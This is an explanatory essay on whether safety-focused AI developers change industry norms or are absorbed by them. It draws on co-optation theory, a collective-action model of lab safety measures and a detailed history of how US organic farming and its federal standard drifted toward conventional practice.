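# Do safety-focused AI developers raise industry norms or get absorbed?

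## What it means to raise an industry's norms or be absorbed by it

Safety-focused developers are companies that build advanced artificial intelligence and give safety as their reason for existing. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and in 2021 a group of its former staff founded Anthropic to put more weight on safety. Both are also frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable models of their time. One argument for starting such a company is that a good example at the front of the field will change how everyone else works, which Anthropic calls a race to the top. Skeptics expect the industry to change the newcomer instead. The newcomer needs money, customers and computing power, and after some years of competing for them it may behave much as its rivals do.

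Organic farming also began with the hope of changing a large industry by example. Researchers have since described a drift toward the scale, inputs and business methods of the farming it opposed, which they call conventionalization. Whether safety-focused AI developers are following the same course depends on what counts as changing an industry or being absorbed by it.

### Norms, co-optation and safety-washing

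A norm is a practice that firms in an industry expect of one another, whether or not a law requires it. An incumbent is a large, established firm whose practices a newcomer hopes to change, though the newcomer can later become an incumbent itself. A niche is a small, protected part of a market where a different practice can survive and develop, perhaps because some customers pay extra for it or because donors and patient investors cover the losses.

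Co-optation means taking in a challenger's people, language or label while leaving established practice largely unchanged. The term owes much to the sociologist Philip Selznick's 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and ran farm programs in the American South. The agency needed local support, so it brought powerful agricultural interests into its decision-making. This eased the opposition, but the farm interests then steered the agency toward their own aims. Safety researchers might similarly change the large AI companies that have hired many of them.

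William Gamson, another American sociologist, made the idea measurable in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). He scored 53 American challenging groups on whether opponents came to accept each one as a legitimate spokesman and whether the people it spoke for gained anything new. He called it co-optation when a group won acceptance without gains, and preemption when it won gains without acceptance.

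Later scholars found this too simple. Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010) point out in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* that a group can fail at its stated program and still win a lot for its constituents, and that constituents sometimes gain things the group did nothing to cause. They study groups that lack political power and deliberately exclude business lobbies, so their findings apply only loosely to a company worth billions. Still, a safety-focused developer's success is separate from the spread of its practices. A lab could disappear into a larger company even as its testing methods spread throughout the industry, or it could grow rich without other developers adopting its practices.

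Dilution means weakening a standard while keeping its name. In markets that rely on labels, much of the dispute is over the text of the standard. *Corporate Cooptation of Organic and Fair Trade Standards* (Jaffee and Howard, 2010) traces how large firms took part in writing and renegotiating the rules for both labels.

Safety-washing means presenting a company as safer than its practices justify. The term is modeled on greenwashing, which describes cases like hotels asking guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake while saving on laundry. An AI company might talk almost entirely about the safety problem most convenient for it, or set up a safety team and show it to journalists but give it no say over releases. If this earns the company the approval it wants, it has less reason to do the expensive safety work.

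Safety-washing is harder to prove than greenwashing. An inspector can measure a factory's emissions, but researchers disagree about what would make an advanced AI system safe, and some regard work on bias or medical errors as safety work in the full sense. An accusation of safety-washing can therefore amount to a complaint that the company backs the wrong research. The accusation is stronger when the accuser can compare a specific promise with what the company later did.

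### How niches meet established industries

In a 2012 article, Adrian Smith and Rob Raven, who study how technologies displace one another, described two ways a practice can spread beyond its niche. In "fit and conform," innovators make the practice competitive on the industry's existing terms, such as price and performance. The practice then no longer needs protection, and the industry has not had to change much. In "stretch and transform," innovators try to change the regulations, what buyers ask for, and what engineers regard as good work. Solar panels fit and conform when they undercut coal on price, while a carbon tax is an example of stretch and transform because it changes the market so that solar panels beat coal sooner.

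A safety technique that also makes a model more useful can spread by conforming to the industry, since any lab would want it. A rule that no model may ship until outsiders have tested it requires transforming the industry. Conforming risks losing the unprofitable parts of a practice, while transforming an industry takes a kind of power that niches seldom have.

Hockerts and Wüstenhagen (2009), in *Greening Goliaths versus Emerging Davids*, look at the firms on either side. Their Davids are small, recent companies for which a social or environmental aim matters at least as much as profit. Their Goliaths are large incumbents for which it is an extra. The two take turns, in four stages:

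1. Idealists start the niche, often in close cooperation with charities, and many never grow beyond it.
2. Once sales pick up, a few premium incumbents add a small product line of their own.
3. More businesslike start-ups arrive with professional investors. Whole Foods Market in the United States is one example.
4. Mass-market companies enter and bring cost-cutting with them, as Walmart did with organic food.

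Pressure on the standard builds late in this sequence. Davids tend to keep their requirements strict, partly out of conviction and partly because a small, demanding niche is less likely to attract a competitor who can outspend them. Goliaths prefer less ambitious requirements. If anything, they are also keener than the Davids to have the requirements written down, because a recognized label makes up for their lack of the pioneers' reputation. Once the requirements are written, Goliaths prefer that they not change.

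Hockerts and Wüstenhagen think the two kinds of firm together move an industry further than either would alone, since the Goliaths reach far more customers. They add that pioneers can have a narrow focus: microfinance lenders knew little about their loans' environmental effects, and some German solar firms drew criticism for low wages. But the evidence is thin, mostly anecdotal case studies from fair trade, organic food, green electricity and microfinance. AI also fits the first stage badly. An organic shop can survive for decades on a few hundred loyal customers, but a company needs enormous sums for computing to train frontier models, so it cannot stay small and remain at the frontier.

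### Five outcomes

When a newcomer with a stricter practice meets an established industry, five things can happen.

- Rivals adopt the practice in substance. Siemens followed its competitor General Electric into wind turbines in 2004, and a turbine generates electricity whoever sells it.
- Rivals adopt it in diluted form. Hockerts and Wüstenhagen read Kraft's use of the Rainforest Alliance label this way, as a route into the fair trade niche without fair trade's minimum prices and long-term contracts.
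- An incumbent buys the newcomer or hires its staff. The expertise moves, and so does control over how to use it.
- The newcomer becomes an incumbent, and its own practice changes from within. Students of microfinance have described charities that turned into regulated lenders and came to resemble ordinary banks.
- The two coexist, with the newcomer serving a small public that cares and the rest of the industry carrying on as before.

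These outcomes can overlap. Researchers on organic farming call it bifurcation when most of a sector dilutes its standards but a small part stays strict. Dilution may not always be a defeat, because a weak safeguard at every lab might prevent more harm than a strong one at a single lab, depending on how much protection the weakened version still provides.

### When a rival copies, and when it does not

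Good intentions aside, a rival will copy a safety measure when the rival itself gains more from it than it costs. The gain can come from customers who prefer a careful supplier, from staff who would rather work for one, and from legal protection if something goes wrong. Preventing harm to the general public doesn't count toward this gain unless some of that harm would have fallen on the company.

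In this example, a pioneer publishes safety test results with each new model and holds finished models back for three months while engineers complete the safeguards. A rival is considering whether to copy each measure. All dollar figures are invented and given in millions.

| | Publish test results | Wait three months while other labs do not | Wait three months when every lab does |
|---|---|---|---|
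| Direct cost | −2 | −70 | −70 |
| Business lost to faster labs | 0 | −330 | 0 |
| Customers won by being safer | +3 | +60 | 0 |
| Staff won by being safer | +1 | +20 | 0 |
| Legal cover | +1 | +20 | +20 |
| Fewer accidents that discredit the whole industry | 0 | 0 | +80 |
| Net | +3 | −300 | +30 |

The rival publishes its test results and does not wait. This suggests that only cheap measures will spread by example, even if costly ones do far more good. The last column shows the effect of a rule that binds every lab. Most of the cost of waiting was business lost to labs that did not wait, and a common rule removes that loss. It also removes the advantage of looking safer than the others, but the lab still gains more than it loses.

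Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three were at OpenAI, call this a collective action problem: every company would be better off if all were careful, yet each expects to do better by cutting corners. They set it out as a game between two companies. Let *a* be what a company gets if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone is careless and *d* if both are careless. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the other being careful. It will be careful if

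*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

With only two labs in the invented market, *a* is 30, *b* is −300 and *d* is 0. A lab that ships while the other waits gains 330 in business and loses 80 in customers and staff, so *c* is 250. No value of *p* makes waiting worthwhile. Even a rival that is certain the pioneer will wait gets 250 by shipping and 30 by waiting too. The pioneer's example reduces the rival's loss from waiting, but only from 300 to 220.

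If a government fines any lab that does not wait, the fine reduces both *c* and *d*. A fine below 220 million does not change what the labs do. At 260 million, a lab will wait if it thinks the other is more likely than not to wait, and above 300 million it will wait whatever it expects the other to do. Trust and penalties can therefore partly substitute for each other. Askell and colleagues list five factors that favor cooperation. One is trust, and the other four are changes to the payoffs: a larger shared gain from being careful, a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone, a smaller gain for one that cheats, and a worse result when every company cheats.

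As in AI, getting to market early is valuable in the drug industry, but regulation, liability law and customers have made drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products, so any race to the bottom would stop at a higher level of safety. Voluntary schemes have a mixed record. Observers generally rate the American nuclear industry's inspection body above the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, possibly because a government regulator with real sanctions backs the nuclear body.

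The model is deliberately pessimistic. Askell and colleagues assume, without believing it, that companies care only about profit. They also assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Some research on other industries finds that later entrants often do better. If that were true of AI, the 330 million in the example would shrink and costlier measures could spread without any law.

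A binding rule raises the problem of who writes it. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He thought established firms most often want the state to control the entry of new rivals. When trucks began to take freight from American railroads, the railroads turned to state weight limits. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks that served two or more railroad stations to a payload of 7,000 pounds, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one and so did not compete with the railroads.

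A rule-making body that serves the firms it is meant to regulate is usually called captured, and the phenomenon is known as regulatory capture. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler's article never uses the phrase. The article's best-known line is too sweeping, and an anniversary essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among its five core weaknesses. Stigler did allow for exceptions, and he observed that politics gives small firms and outsiders more say than an unregulated market would.

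A safety-focused developer that asks for regulation may want to escape the trap in the table or to burden competitors, and the request looks the same either way. The content of the rule is better evidence of the motive. A floor, the minimum a rule requires, can be set at a level that the largest companies already meet and smaller ones cannot. A ceiling, which forbids others to require more, protects incumbents from stricter rules elsewhere.

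### Questions for each case

Dates only partly settle who adopted a practice first, because a practice often has several versions, and the earliest may have come from a university or a government. It also matters what the first mover gave up, because we can learn little about whether an example can change an industry from a practice that required no sacrifice. The first mover may have spent money, accepted delays, lost customers or chosen not to sell a model.

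Finding out which companies followed a safety-focused developer, and what they adopted, requires comparing both what companies published and what they did. Amenta and colleagues divide lawmaking into getting an issue onto the agenda, settling the law's content, passing it and carrying it out. According to the research they review, protest has the most influence at the agenda stage. Influence among companies could follow a similar pattern, where a rival may publish a safety policy long before it turns down any revenue because of one.

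A practice can spread without labs copying the pioneer. Labs that adopt it in the same year may be responding to the same government or the same scandal, or the practice may make their products better. Copying is more plausible when a later adopter reuses the pioneer's wording or structure, or when a lab under the same outside pressure but with less contact with the pioneer does something different.

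It can take years to find out whether the practice lasted under competition. A promise to delay a model requires no sacrifice until the model is ready before its safeguards and a competitor is about to release its own.

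## How organic farming in California came to resemble conventional farming

Organic farmers grow food without synthetic fertilizers or pesticides. Many of the Californians who took it up in the 1960s and 1970s also wanted an alternative to industrial farming as a whole. They enriched the soil with compost and with cover crops, which are grown for that purpose rather than for sale, and they preferred small, varied farms that sold locally. Certification programs check farms' methods and license them to use a label. The first American program began in Santa Cruz in 1973, and *Fast food/organic food* (Guthman, 2003) describes its founders as a ragged group of about fifty hippie farmers.

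Health food stores sold most organic produce until two pesticide scares, over watermelons in 1986 and apples a few years later, led other shoppers to look for it. California's certified organic acreage quadrupled. Even so, organic sales in 1992 were between $75 million and $85 million, less than half a percent of the state's farm sales, and nearly two-thirds of organic growers took in under $10,000 a year.

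### Seventy interviews along the supply chain

In *Consolidating the Commodity Chain*, Buck, Getz and Guthman (1996) studied how large farm companies were entering the organic market. They interviewed more than seventy people between October and December 1995, including vegetable growers, distributors and regulators. Some well-known companies converted their own fields or added an organic product line, while others bought organic businesses. A field had to be farmed under organic rules for three years before its crops could carry the organic label, and one large lettuce company avoided the wait by buying two tracts of land that already qualified.

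Most of the profit lay outside the growing itself. Buck and colleagues describe a process they call appropriation, in which a job farmers used to do themselves becomes a product or service that someone else sells. Growers who had made their own compost began to buy it, and specialist companies took over washing and packing. The large firms left much of the growing, with its exposure to pests and weather, to smaller contractors. Buck and colleagues also reported in *From Farm to Table* (1997), the journal version of the study, that industrial processing was taking a rising share of the food's value.

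Farm practice had begun to split between large and small growers, which Buck and colleagues called a bifurcation. One company grew only carrots on 45,000 acres, 1,500 of them organic, and an organic carrot grower might plant in the desert in winter and move to higher ground for the summer. Near San Francisco, by contrast, a 24-acre farm delivered purple Peruvian potatoes and unusual beets to an expensive restaurant. Buck and colleagues also thought that the large growers affected what the small ones could do, since many small farms had already stopped growing baby salad greens that no longer made them money.

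Seventy interviews can show that a practice exists but not how common it is. The report was also more cautious than its later reputation suggests. It found that most organic food still came from people whose methods and beliefs conflicted with those of conventional agriculture, and that the shift toward conventional farming was happening in the most profitable crops.

### How salad mix became a commodity

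Guthman later interviewed more than 150 Californian growers in 1997 and 1998, about a fifth of whom had grown organic salad mix at some point. The history of salad mix shows how a high price can attract growers who then bring the price down.

In 1981 an organic farmer named Warren Weber began selling cut baby greens to Chez Panisse, a restaurant in Berkeley. Other chefs began serving them too, and expensive supermarkets were soon charging more than $12 a pound. Growers passed around a story about a small city lot that had earned the equivalent of $100,000 an acre in a year. One grower told Guthman that the figure was "heavily extrapolated," but the story helped give the crop its reputation for profit.

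New growers came in, many of them to get away from low-priced crops such as cotton and sugar beets. Todd Koons, a former Chez Panisse chef, started a salad company that hired a different grower for each kind of leaf. Other salad companies copied the arrangement and preferred to hire conventional farmers, whom they considered more professional and reliable. A farmer with a contract for one kind of leaf had good reason to plant a whole field of it, and could keep growing conventional crops in the next field.

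Baby greens needed few pesticides because growers picked them young, but they needed nitrogen. Growers increasingly supplied it with soluble fertilizers such as Chilean nitrate, which organic rules allowed even though it can kill soil organisms and pollute groundwater. Since the greens matured quickly, a grower who bought fertilizer could harvest several crops a year from the same ground.

Within five years the retail price of organic salad mix fell from over $12 a pound to $4, and many specialist growers switched to other unusual crops. Investigators then linked a food poisoning outbreak with 61 illnesses to contaminated bags. Regulators responded by demanding more inspections and better washing equipment, which cost small producers more per bag than large ones. Koons's company went bankrupt in 1996. Earthbound Farm, which two Santa Cruz graduates had started by selling berries and lettuce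 to restaurants, merged with other businesses and formed partnerships with big conventional vegetable growers. By 2001 the combined company farmed 7,000 organic acres and was the largest organic produce grower in North America.

Outside corporations therefore played a smaller part on the farm than the word "takeover" implies. UC Santa Cruz's 2004 press release, *Organic agriculture at a crossroads*, quotes Guthman calling the corporate takeover of organic farming a misconception. Much of the growth came from successful organic companies that recruited conventional farmers, who brought their technical skills, buyers and labor practices with them.

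Cheaper salad did reach people who would never have paid $12 for it. An organic industry leader joked to Guthman that salad mix had reduced pesticide use in California more than all the campaigning for reform. But pesticide use in the state rose sharply during the 1990s. By the end of the decade, some large producers, including Earthbound's successor, were also selling non-organic salad under other brand names, partly because the price of organic salad no longer justified the trouble of certification.

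### What rising land values do to a careful grower

A lower price reduces a grower's income but doesn't necessarily change how the grower farms. In *Back to the Land*, Guthman (2004) explains the change in farming by the cost of land. She treats the organic premium as a rent in the economic sense, meaning income beyond what it takes to keep someone producing. Rival growers can compete this rent away by increasing supply, and landowners can collect it by charging more for their fields.

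This example uses invented figures for one acre over one year. A careful grower raises two salad crops and grows a cover crop for the rest of the year. An intensive grower raises four salad crops and buys fertilizer, which reduces the earnings from each by $100. Land suited to salad is scarce. It rents for $500 at first because conventional vegetable growers can afford that much.

| | Careful grower, early | Intensive grower, early | Careful grower, later | Intensive grower, later |
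|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad crops | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Earnings per crop before rent | $1,000 | $900 | $500 | $400 |
| Earnings per year before rent | $2,000 | $3,600 | $1,000 | $1,600 |
| Rent | $500 | $500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Left for the grower | $1,500 | $3,100 | −$500 | $100 |

Between the two periods, competition cuts the earnings from each crop by $500. The careful grower could survive this at the old rent, since two crops still earn twice that amount. But an intensive grower can now pay up to $1,600 for the same acre, so landlords can ask for $1,500. At that rent, the careful grower loses $500 a year and must intensify or leave. If buyers of farmland expect a 5 percent return, the price of the acre rises from $10,000 to $30,000.

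A farmer who bought land early and has paid it off can carry on as before. Careful farming still brings in $1,000 a year, though leasing the field to an intensive grower would bring in $1,500. The pressure to farm intensively is therefore greatest for tenants and new farmers, while an owner with strong convictions or a second income can resist it for a long time.

The premium affects farming in the way Guthman claims only insofar as it raises land values, which is the least measured step in the argument. Other Californian crops suggest that it can. Guthman told Grillot and Larchet (2014), in *Alternative Foods, Activism and Strawberries in California*, that strawberry growers expected about $50,000 an acre in sales and that some strawberry land had reportedly sold for $100,000 an acre, as much as vineyards in the Napa Valley. The sale price is hearsay, and the strawberry industry relied heavily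 on chemical fumigants, so the example is weak evidence of how much the organic premium itself adds.

### Rules about inputs

Guthman also holds the organic movement partly responsible. According to UC Santa Cruz's *First major study of organic farming in California yields surprises*, an account of her 2004 book *Agrarian Dreams*, the movement's leaders chose to work through the market rather than the state. They wrote their own standards and relied on independent certifiers to verify compliance. The standards dealt mainly with materials, such as which fertilizers a farmer could use, and said much less about processes such as cover cropping. A conventional grower could therefore practice what researchers call input substitution, replacing each banned product with a permitted one and otherwise farming much as before.

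The illustration above gives some support to this argument. If the rules had required a long cover crop every year, no certified grower could have raised more than two salad crops. At the later prices, nobody could then have paid more than $1,000 in rent from organic salad income, and the careful grower would at least have broken even. Salad prices would probably have stayed higher too, because each acre would have produced less. That would have protected the practice but kept organic salad a luxury for longer.

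Because growers designed the organic rules, the rules largely left out farmworkers' wages and conditions. Some organic growers had their workers weed with short-handled hoes, which forced them to stoop. Guthman writes that California would have banned the practice if the organic and ornamental flower industries had not lobbied against the ban at the last minute.

The price premium rewards farmers for meeting the organic standard, but it lasts only while organic food is scarce. So it also gives certified growers a reason to keep others out, even though the program is meant to spread. Guthman would rather see governments ban pesticides and pay farmers to farm sustainably, since neither policy depends on scarcity.

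### Who bought the organic brands

Ownership changed much more in food processing than in farming. Howard, in *Consolidation in the North American Organic Food Processing Sector, 1997 to 2007*, traced acquisitions through company reports and the business press and found that a third of North America's thirty largest food processors had bought organic brands during the decade. Most purchases of pioneering companies came between the first draft of a U.S. national organic standard in 1997 and its full introduction in 2002. These purchases peaked in 1999, when General Mills paid an estimated $70 million for Cascadian Farm, which had begun as a collective farm in the 1970s, and its sister brand Muir Glen.

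Buyers typically paid about twice a company's annual sales, a high price in the food industry, partly to get a name that shoppers trusted. Whole Foods declined to stock an organic chicken brand from the meat company Tyson because shoppers would connect it too easily with its owner, but it kept selling organic brands whose labels did not name their corporate parents. The granola maker Bear Naked's website gave a detailed company history that began when its founders met at age eleven and stopped just before they sold the business to Kellogg.

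Changes of ownership affected products differently. Under Coca-Cola, the juice brand Odwalla used an estimated 5 percent or less organic ingredients across its range. Earthbound's successor, a partnership with conventional produce companies, converted from mixed to entirely organic production. Howard concludes that the evidence strongly supports the conventionalization thesis off the farm. That evidence can't show how the farmers who supplied these companies treated their soil.

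### Whether the same thing happened elsewhere

In *Conventionalisation of organic farming practices*, Darnhofer, Lindenthal and colleagues (2010) review the long debate that followed the Californian study. They think the central questions are whether the pattern is universal and whether it is inevitable.

European studies found signs of conventionalization in several countries. Organic farms were getting larger in Denmark and Germany. Norwegian dairy farmers who converted late fed their cows larger amounts of concentrated feed than earlier converts did, and recorded more disease treatments per cow. Some crop farmers applied so much permitted fertilizer that nitrate levels rose in organic carrots. But a Europe-wide study concluded in 2007 that conventionalization was not yet dominant. European farmers receive public payments for looking after the landscape and environment, so they depend less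 on crop prices than California farmers do.

Some apparent signs of convergence with conventional farming may have other causes. In Austria, most of the farms that were organic in the late 1990s were dairy farms on grassland. Crop farms, which already kept few animals, began converting after 2000, so the average number of animals per organic farm would have fallen even if no farmer had changed anything. Comparisons of early and late converts can also mislead, because newcomers may come to think more like pioneers as they learn. Darnhofer and colleagues wanted studies that followed the same farmers for years, but knew of none.

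German findings about recent converts to organic farming depend on whom they are compared with. One survey cited in a review found later converts somewhat less concerned about the environment than earlier ones. *Are the motives of recent adopters in line with the conventionalisation hypothesis?* (Best, 2006) instead compared recent converts with conventional farmers. The converts cared less about high yields and market prices and more about avoiding chemicals, although they were also more interested in subsidies. Both findings can be true if recent converts fall somewhere between earlier converts and conventional farmers.

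Other critics doubted that large companies could push small organic farms aside. In *Dependent Reproduction of Alternative Modes of Agriculture*, Coombes and Campbell (1998) used the case of New Zealand to argue that researchers had overstated how easily this could happen. Large and small growers there could even help each other, since the large ones might pay for research or open up markets while selling different products. In *Letting Go of ‘Conventionalisation’*, Schewe (2014) found that many organic dairy farms in New Zealand had gone back to relying on family members for labor while conventional farms were hiring more outside workers.

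Guthman replied to the critics in 2004 that the survival of small farms does not settle whether organic farming is becoming conventional. According to Darnhofer and colleagues, she argued that once agribusiness enters, it changes conditions for every organic grower, including those who never sign a contract with it. A small farm might stay in business by copying the large farms' methods, or because the family accepts a lower income, and a count of farms would show neither. Guthman also accepted that government support and the existing structure of farming were likely to affect how far conventionalization goes, so California's experience is less of a general law than some critics thought.

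Nikol and Jansen (2021), in *Rethinking conventionalisation*, side with Guthman on the method. They think critics have fixed on bifurcation, a word the original study used only in passing, and lost sight of its main point about how large and small growers affect each other. But they also found that the division into agribusiness and small idealists fits the Philippines poorly. They studied government documents, interviewed staff of a farmers' network called MASIPAG, and drew on interviews with 26 of its members in one village. They distinguish four kinds of organic producer:

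- export companies with international certification
- commercial family farms of the kind a government program promotes
- smallholders who eat much of what they grow and sell the surplus locally
- poorer households that also depend on work off the farm

In the village, many farmers grew rice organically but used synthetic fertilizer on the vegetables they sold, because traders wanted carrots and chilies of a certain size and color. A 2010 law limited the organic label to farms certified by an accredited outside body, and most small farmers could not afford certification. A cheaper system, in which farmers inspect one another, did not get permanent legal recognition until 2020.

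These studies suggest that conventionalization is a strong tendency under particular conditions. In California, land was expensive, farmers depended on market prices for their income, and the organic standard allowed intensive methods. Where one of these conditions is missing, the result can be quite different.

### Organic methods on conventional farms

Certified organic farming has stayed small in North America. In the mid-1990s, the head of an American organic research foundation predicted that it would quickly reach 10 percent of the US farm economy once national rules took effect. It accounted for about 1 percent of US agricultural output in 2004, according to UC Santa Cruz, and in 2014 Guthman put it at 1 percent of US farmland. In Canada, organics make up around 3 percent of grocery sales and 1.5 percent of farmland, The Conversation reports. Worldwide, however, organic sales grew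 eightfold between 2000 and 2022, to about $160 billion.

Because so little land carries the organic label, the movement's effect on other farms could matter more than how strictly organic farms follow its principles. A researcher who visited twelve recently converted Canadian farms in 2017 found that six still farmed part of their land conventionally. All six had begun using organic techniques on that land too, planting cover crops, spreading compost or manure, and using fewer of the most toxic pesticides. One farm on Prince Edward Island cut its use of nitrogen fertilizer by about 10 percent. The largest, Kroeker Farms in Manitoba, had 4,800 organic acres and about 20,000 conventional ones. Its chief executive explained in The Conversation that pests tend to flare up after a broad, lethal spray, so the company tried to use gentler products everywhere.

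Six farms are a tiny sample, and all of them had already chosen to try organic growing. The techniques spread between fields within the same business, which is easier than spreading to a skeptical neighbor. The farmers adopted them largely because they worked and often cost less than conventional methods. A practice that reduces a farmer's costs doesn't need a price premium, so competition does not threaten it the way it threatens practices that do.

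A farmer who does more than the rules require gets little credit for it. Steckley and Steckley (2026), in *Organic Carrots and Conventional Sticks*, describe an Ontario dairy farmer who plants cover crops after every harvest and rarely plows, but also uses the weedkiller glyphosate. A processor mixes her milk with that of a neighbor who plows every year, and shoppers see only whether milk is organic. Steckley and Steckley conclude that governments should raise the legal minimum for all farms instead of adding more labels.

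In *Breaking the cycles of co-optation*, the retired agricultural economist Ikerd (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. He argues that large companies have captured organic, sustainable, local and now regenerative farming in turn, each time by redefining an ideal as a set of practices they could carry out. He would avoid uniform national standards and instead build trust-based networks of local farms. That might protect committed growers' standards from dilution, but it would place no requirements on farms outside the network.

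## How large companies weakened the organic and fair trade standards

American organic growers asked for the national standard that larger companies later tried to loosen. In the 1980s, states and private certifiers each had their own definition of organic food. An organic soup company's certifier might not recognize the one that had approved the carrots, and some sellers passed off ordinary produce as organic. According to Modern Farmer's 2015 interview *How Has Organic Certification Stood Up to the Test of Time?*, California Certified Organic Farmers, which began in Santa Cruz in 1973, won a state law in 1990 and led the push for a federal one.

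Jaffee and Howard's 2010 article on co-optation follows the federal organic standard from then on and compares it with fair trade, where private organizations write the rules. In both cases, big companies entered a market that a movement had built, and the rules became easier for them to meet. But several attempts to weaken the organic standard failed, and those failures help explain why other attempts succeeded.

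### A floor that was also a ceiling

The Organic Foods Production Act of 1990 directed the Department of Agriculture to write one national rule and created a National Organic Standards Board to advise it. The Secretary of Agriculture appoints the board's fifteen members: four farmers, two food processors, three environmentalists, three representatives of consumers and the public, one retailer, one scientist and one certifier. On most matters the board only gives advice, but the department cannot allow a synthetic substance in organic food or farming unless the board has recommended it.

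The US Department of Agriculture's first draft of the organic rule, in December 1997, would have allowed irradiation, sewage sludge and genetic engineering. Irradiation kills microbes by exposing food to radiation, and sewage sludge is a cheap fertilizer that can contain heavy metals. The public sent in 275,603 comments, most of them hostile, and the department dropped all three. The revised rule took full effect in October 2002.

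Under that rule, a certifier could no longer require more than the federal minimum as a condition of certification or of using its own seal. A certifier that wanted every dairy cow to spend six months of the year on pasture could offer to verify this as an extra, but it still had to certify farms that declined. A state could set stricter requirements only with the department's approval.

The ceiling let ingredients move between certifiers without a new argument each time. Mark Lipson, who became the California program's first paid employee in 1985 and later advised the department on organic farming, defends the single standard. He told Modern Farmer that grading organic food as gold, silver or bronze would complicate a fragile system, and that organic should mean one thing to shoppers. The drawback is that a certifier cannot make its organic seal worth more by demanding more of farmers.

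The way certifiers are paid makes this drawback worse. Farms and processors choose their certifier and pay its fees, so a strict certifier may lose clients to a more lenient one. Federal accreditation limits how lenient a certifier can be. But certifiers can't compete by setting tougher requirements, so they compete on price, service and leniency in doubtful cases.

### Two failed attempts and one that succeeded

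In February 2003, a Georgia congressman added a rider, a clause on an unrelated subject, to that year's main spending bill. He did it to help Fieldale Farms, a chicken company in his state that did not want to pay for organic feed. The rider barred the Department of Agriculture from enforcing the organic feed requirement unless organic feed was available for no more than twice the price of ordinary feed. Chickens raised on ordinary feed could then have carried the organic label. Farmers, consumer groups and the Organic Trade Association, the industry's main lobby, objected, and Congress repealed the rider within about two months.

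In April 2004, the department issued directives that reinterpreted the rule without going through the board. The directives would have made it easier to treat dairy cows with antibiotics and to feed livestock fishmeal containing synthetic preservatives. They would also have let farmers use some pesticides without knowing every ingredient. After more protests, the Secretary of Agriculture withdrew the directives the following month.

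Arthur Harvey, a blueberry farmer and organic inspector in Maine, thought the 2002 rule was already weaker than the 1990 law. He sued the department, and in January 2005 a federal appeals court agreed with him on three points:

- The law did not allow synthetic substances in the processing of food sold as organic, although the rule permitted some, such as the thickener xanthan gum.
- Certifiers could not decide case by case that an organic ingredient was too hard to find and let a company use a non-organic one.
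- A dairy farmer converting a herd could not use feed that was one-fifth non-organic during the first nine months of the final year.

Under the ruling, many processed foods could have lost their organic labels. Companies could still have sold them as "made with organic ingredients," a lesser category with looser rules. Instead, the Organic Trade Association, which had opposed the feed rider two years earlier, lobbied for a new rider, and Congress passed it in November 2005. The new rider amended the law to allow synthetic substances in processing. It also let the department speed up approval of non-organic ingredients when organic ones ran short, and let farmers feed herds converting to organic with crops from land in its last year of conversion.

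The 2005 rider mostly kept existing practice legal, so shoppers would have noticed little change in their food. But it ruled out a stricter reading of the law that a court had just endorsed. Campaigners protested as they had in 2003, but this time much of the organic industry opposed them. In 2003, established organic companies had good reason to stop one chicken producer from undercutting them, but in 2005 many of them relied on the substances that Harvey had challenged.

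### Who sits on the board and who enforces the rule

A company can also influence the rule through the people who advise on it. In 2005 the department gave one of the board's consumer seats to an employee of General Mills, which owned several organic brands. She resigned after protests, and the department later appointed her to the scientist's seat.

Voting procedure can matter as much as appointments. Before 2013, permission to use a synthetic substance expired after five years unless two-thirds of the board voted to renew it. That year the department reversed the default, so a substance now stays on the list unless two-thirds vote to remove it. Two-thirds of the fifteen-member board is ten votes, so six members, who could previously block a renewal, can now block a removal.

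Lipson calls the idea that corporations have watered down the standard "glib and inaccurate." In his view the board does not lean heavily toward agribusiness, and critics who build fundraising campaigns around the charge help conventional farming by persuading shoppers that organic food isn't worth its price. He also told Modern Farmer that most of the permitted synthetic materials were for processing, and that growers had lost more synthetics than they had gained. In 2014, for example, growers lost permission to spray apple and pear trees with antibiotics. Lipson had worked on the standard for decades and had an interest in defending it. Still, his distinction between farming and processing fits the Harvey case, where the largest concession was to processors.

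Lax enforcement can weaken a standard without changing its text. Aurora Organic Dairy, a Colorado company with thousands of cows, supplied supermarket chains with milk for their own organic brands. After complaints from the Cornucopia Institute, a farm policy watchdog, the U.S. Department of Agriculture alleged in 2007 that Aurora had willfully broken the organic rule in 14 ways, including by giving cows too little pasture. The department threatened to revoke the company's certification but settled for a year's probation and a smaller herd at one site, and it imposed no fine.

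Part of the trouble was that the rule required access to pasture without saying how much. In 2010, three years after the Aurora dispute ended in a light penalty for the company, the department tightened the rule for all companies. Cows must graze for at least 120 days a year and get at least 30 percent of their feed from pasture during the grazing season.

Relying on certifiers also left room for fraud. In 2019 a federal court sentenced a Missouri farmer, Randy Constant, to ten years in prison for selling ordinary grain as organic. His sales came to at least $142 million, and he had kept his certification for years. A stronger enforcement rule that took effect in March 2024 requires certification for more traders and brokers, an electronic certificate for every organic import, and unannounced inspections of at least 5 percent of each certifier's clients every year.

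*Organic Insider* (2026), a department newsletter reprinted by the Texas newspaper The Gilmer Mirror, reports that importers now file more than 3,500 of the certificates every week. Officials compare them with customs records to find suspicious shipments. Between January and June 2026 they blocked more than 417 metric tons of goods worth over $8.3 million, including soybean meal, flour and mangoes. Inspectors also visited farms and slaughterhouses in Australia and Uruguay, which together sold the United States $828 million of organic beef in 2025. They found no major violations in Uruguay and described the problems in Australia as minor. The department is reporting on its own work, and the weight of blocked goods doesn't show how much fraud got through.

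### Hydroponics, hens and stricter labels

Hydroponic growers raise plants without soil and feed them nutrients dissolved in water. Many organic farmers regard organic hydroponics as a contradiction, since their movement began with the care of soil. Defenders say hydroponics can save water and land and still avoid banned pesticides. In 2010 the board recommended excluding soil-less farms from the organic program, but the department did not adopt the recommendation.

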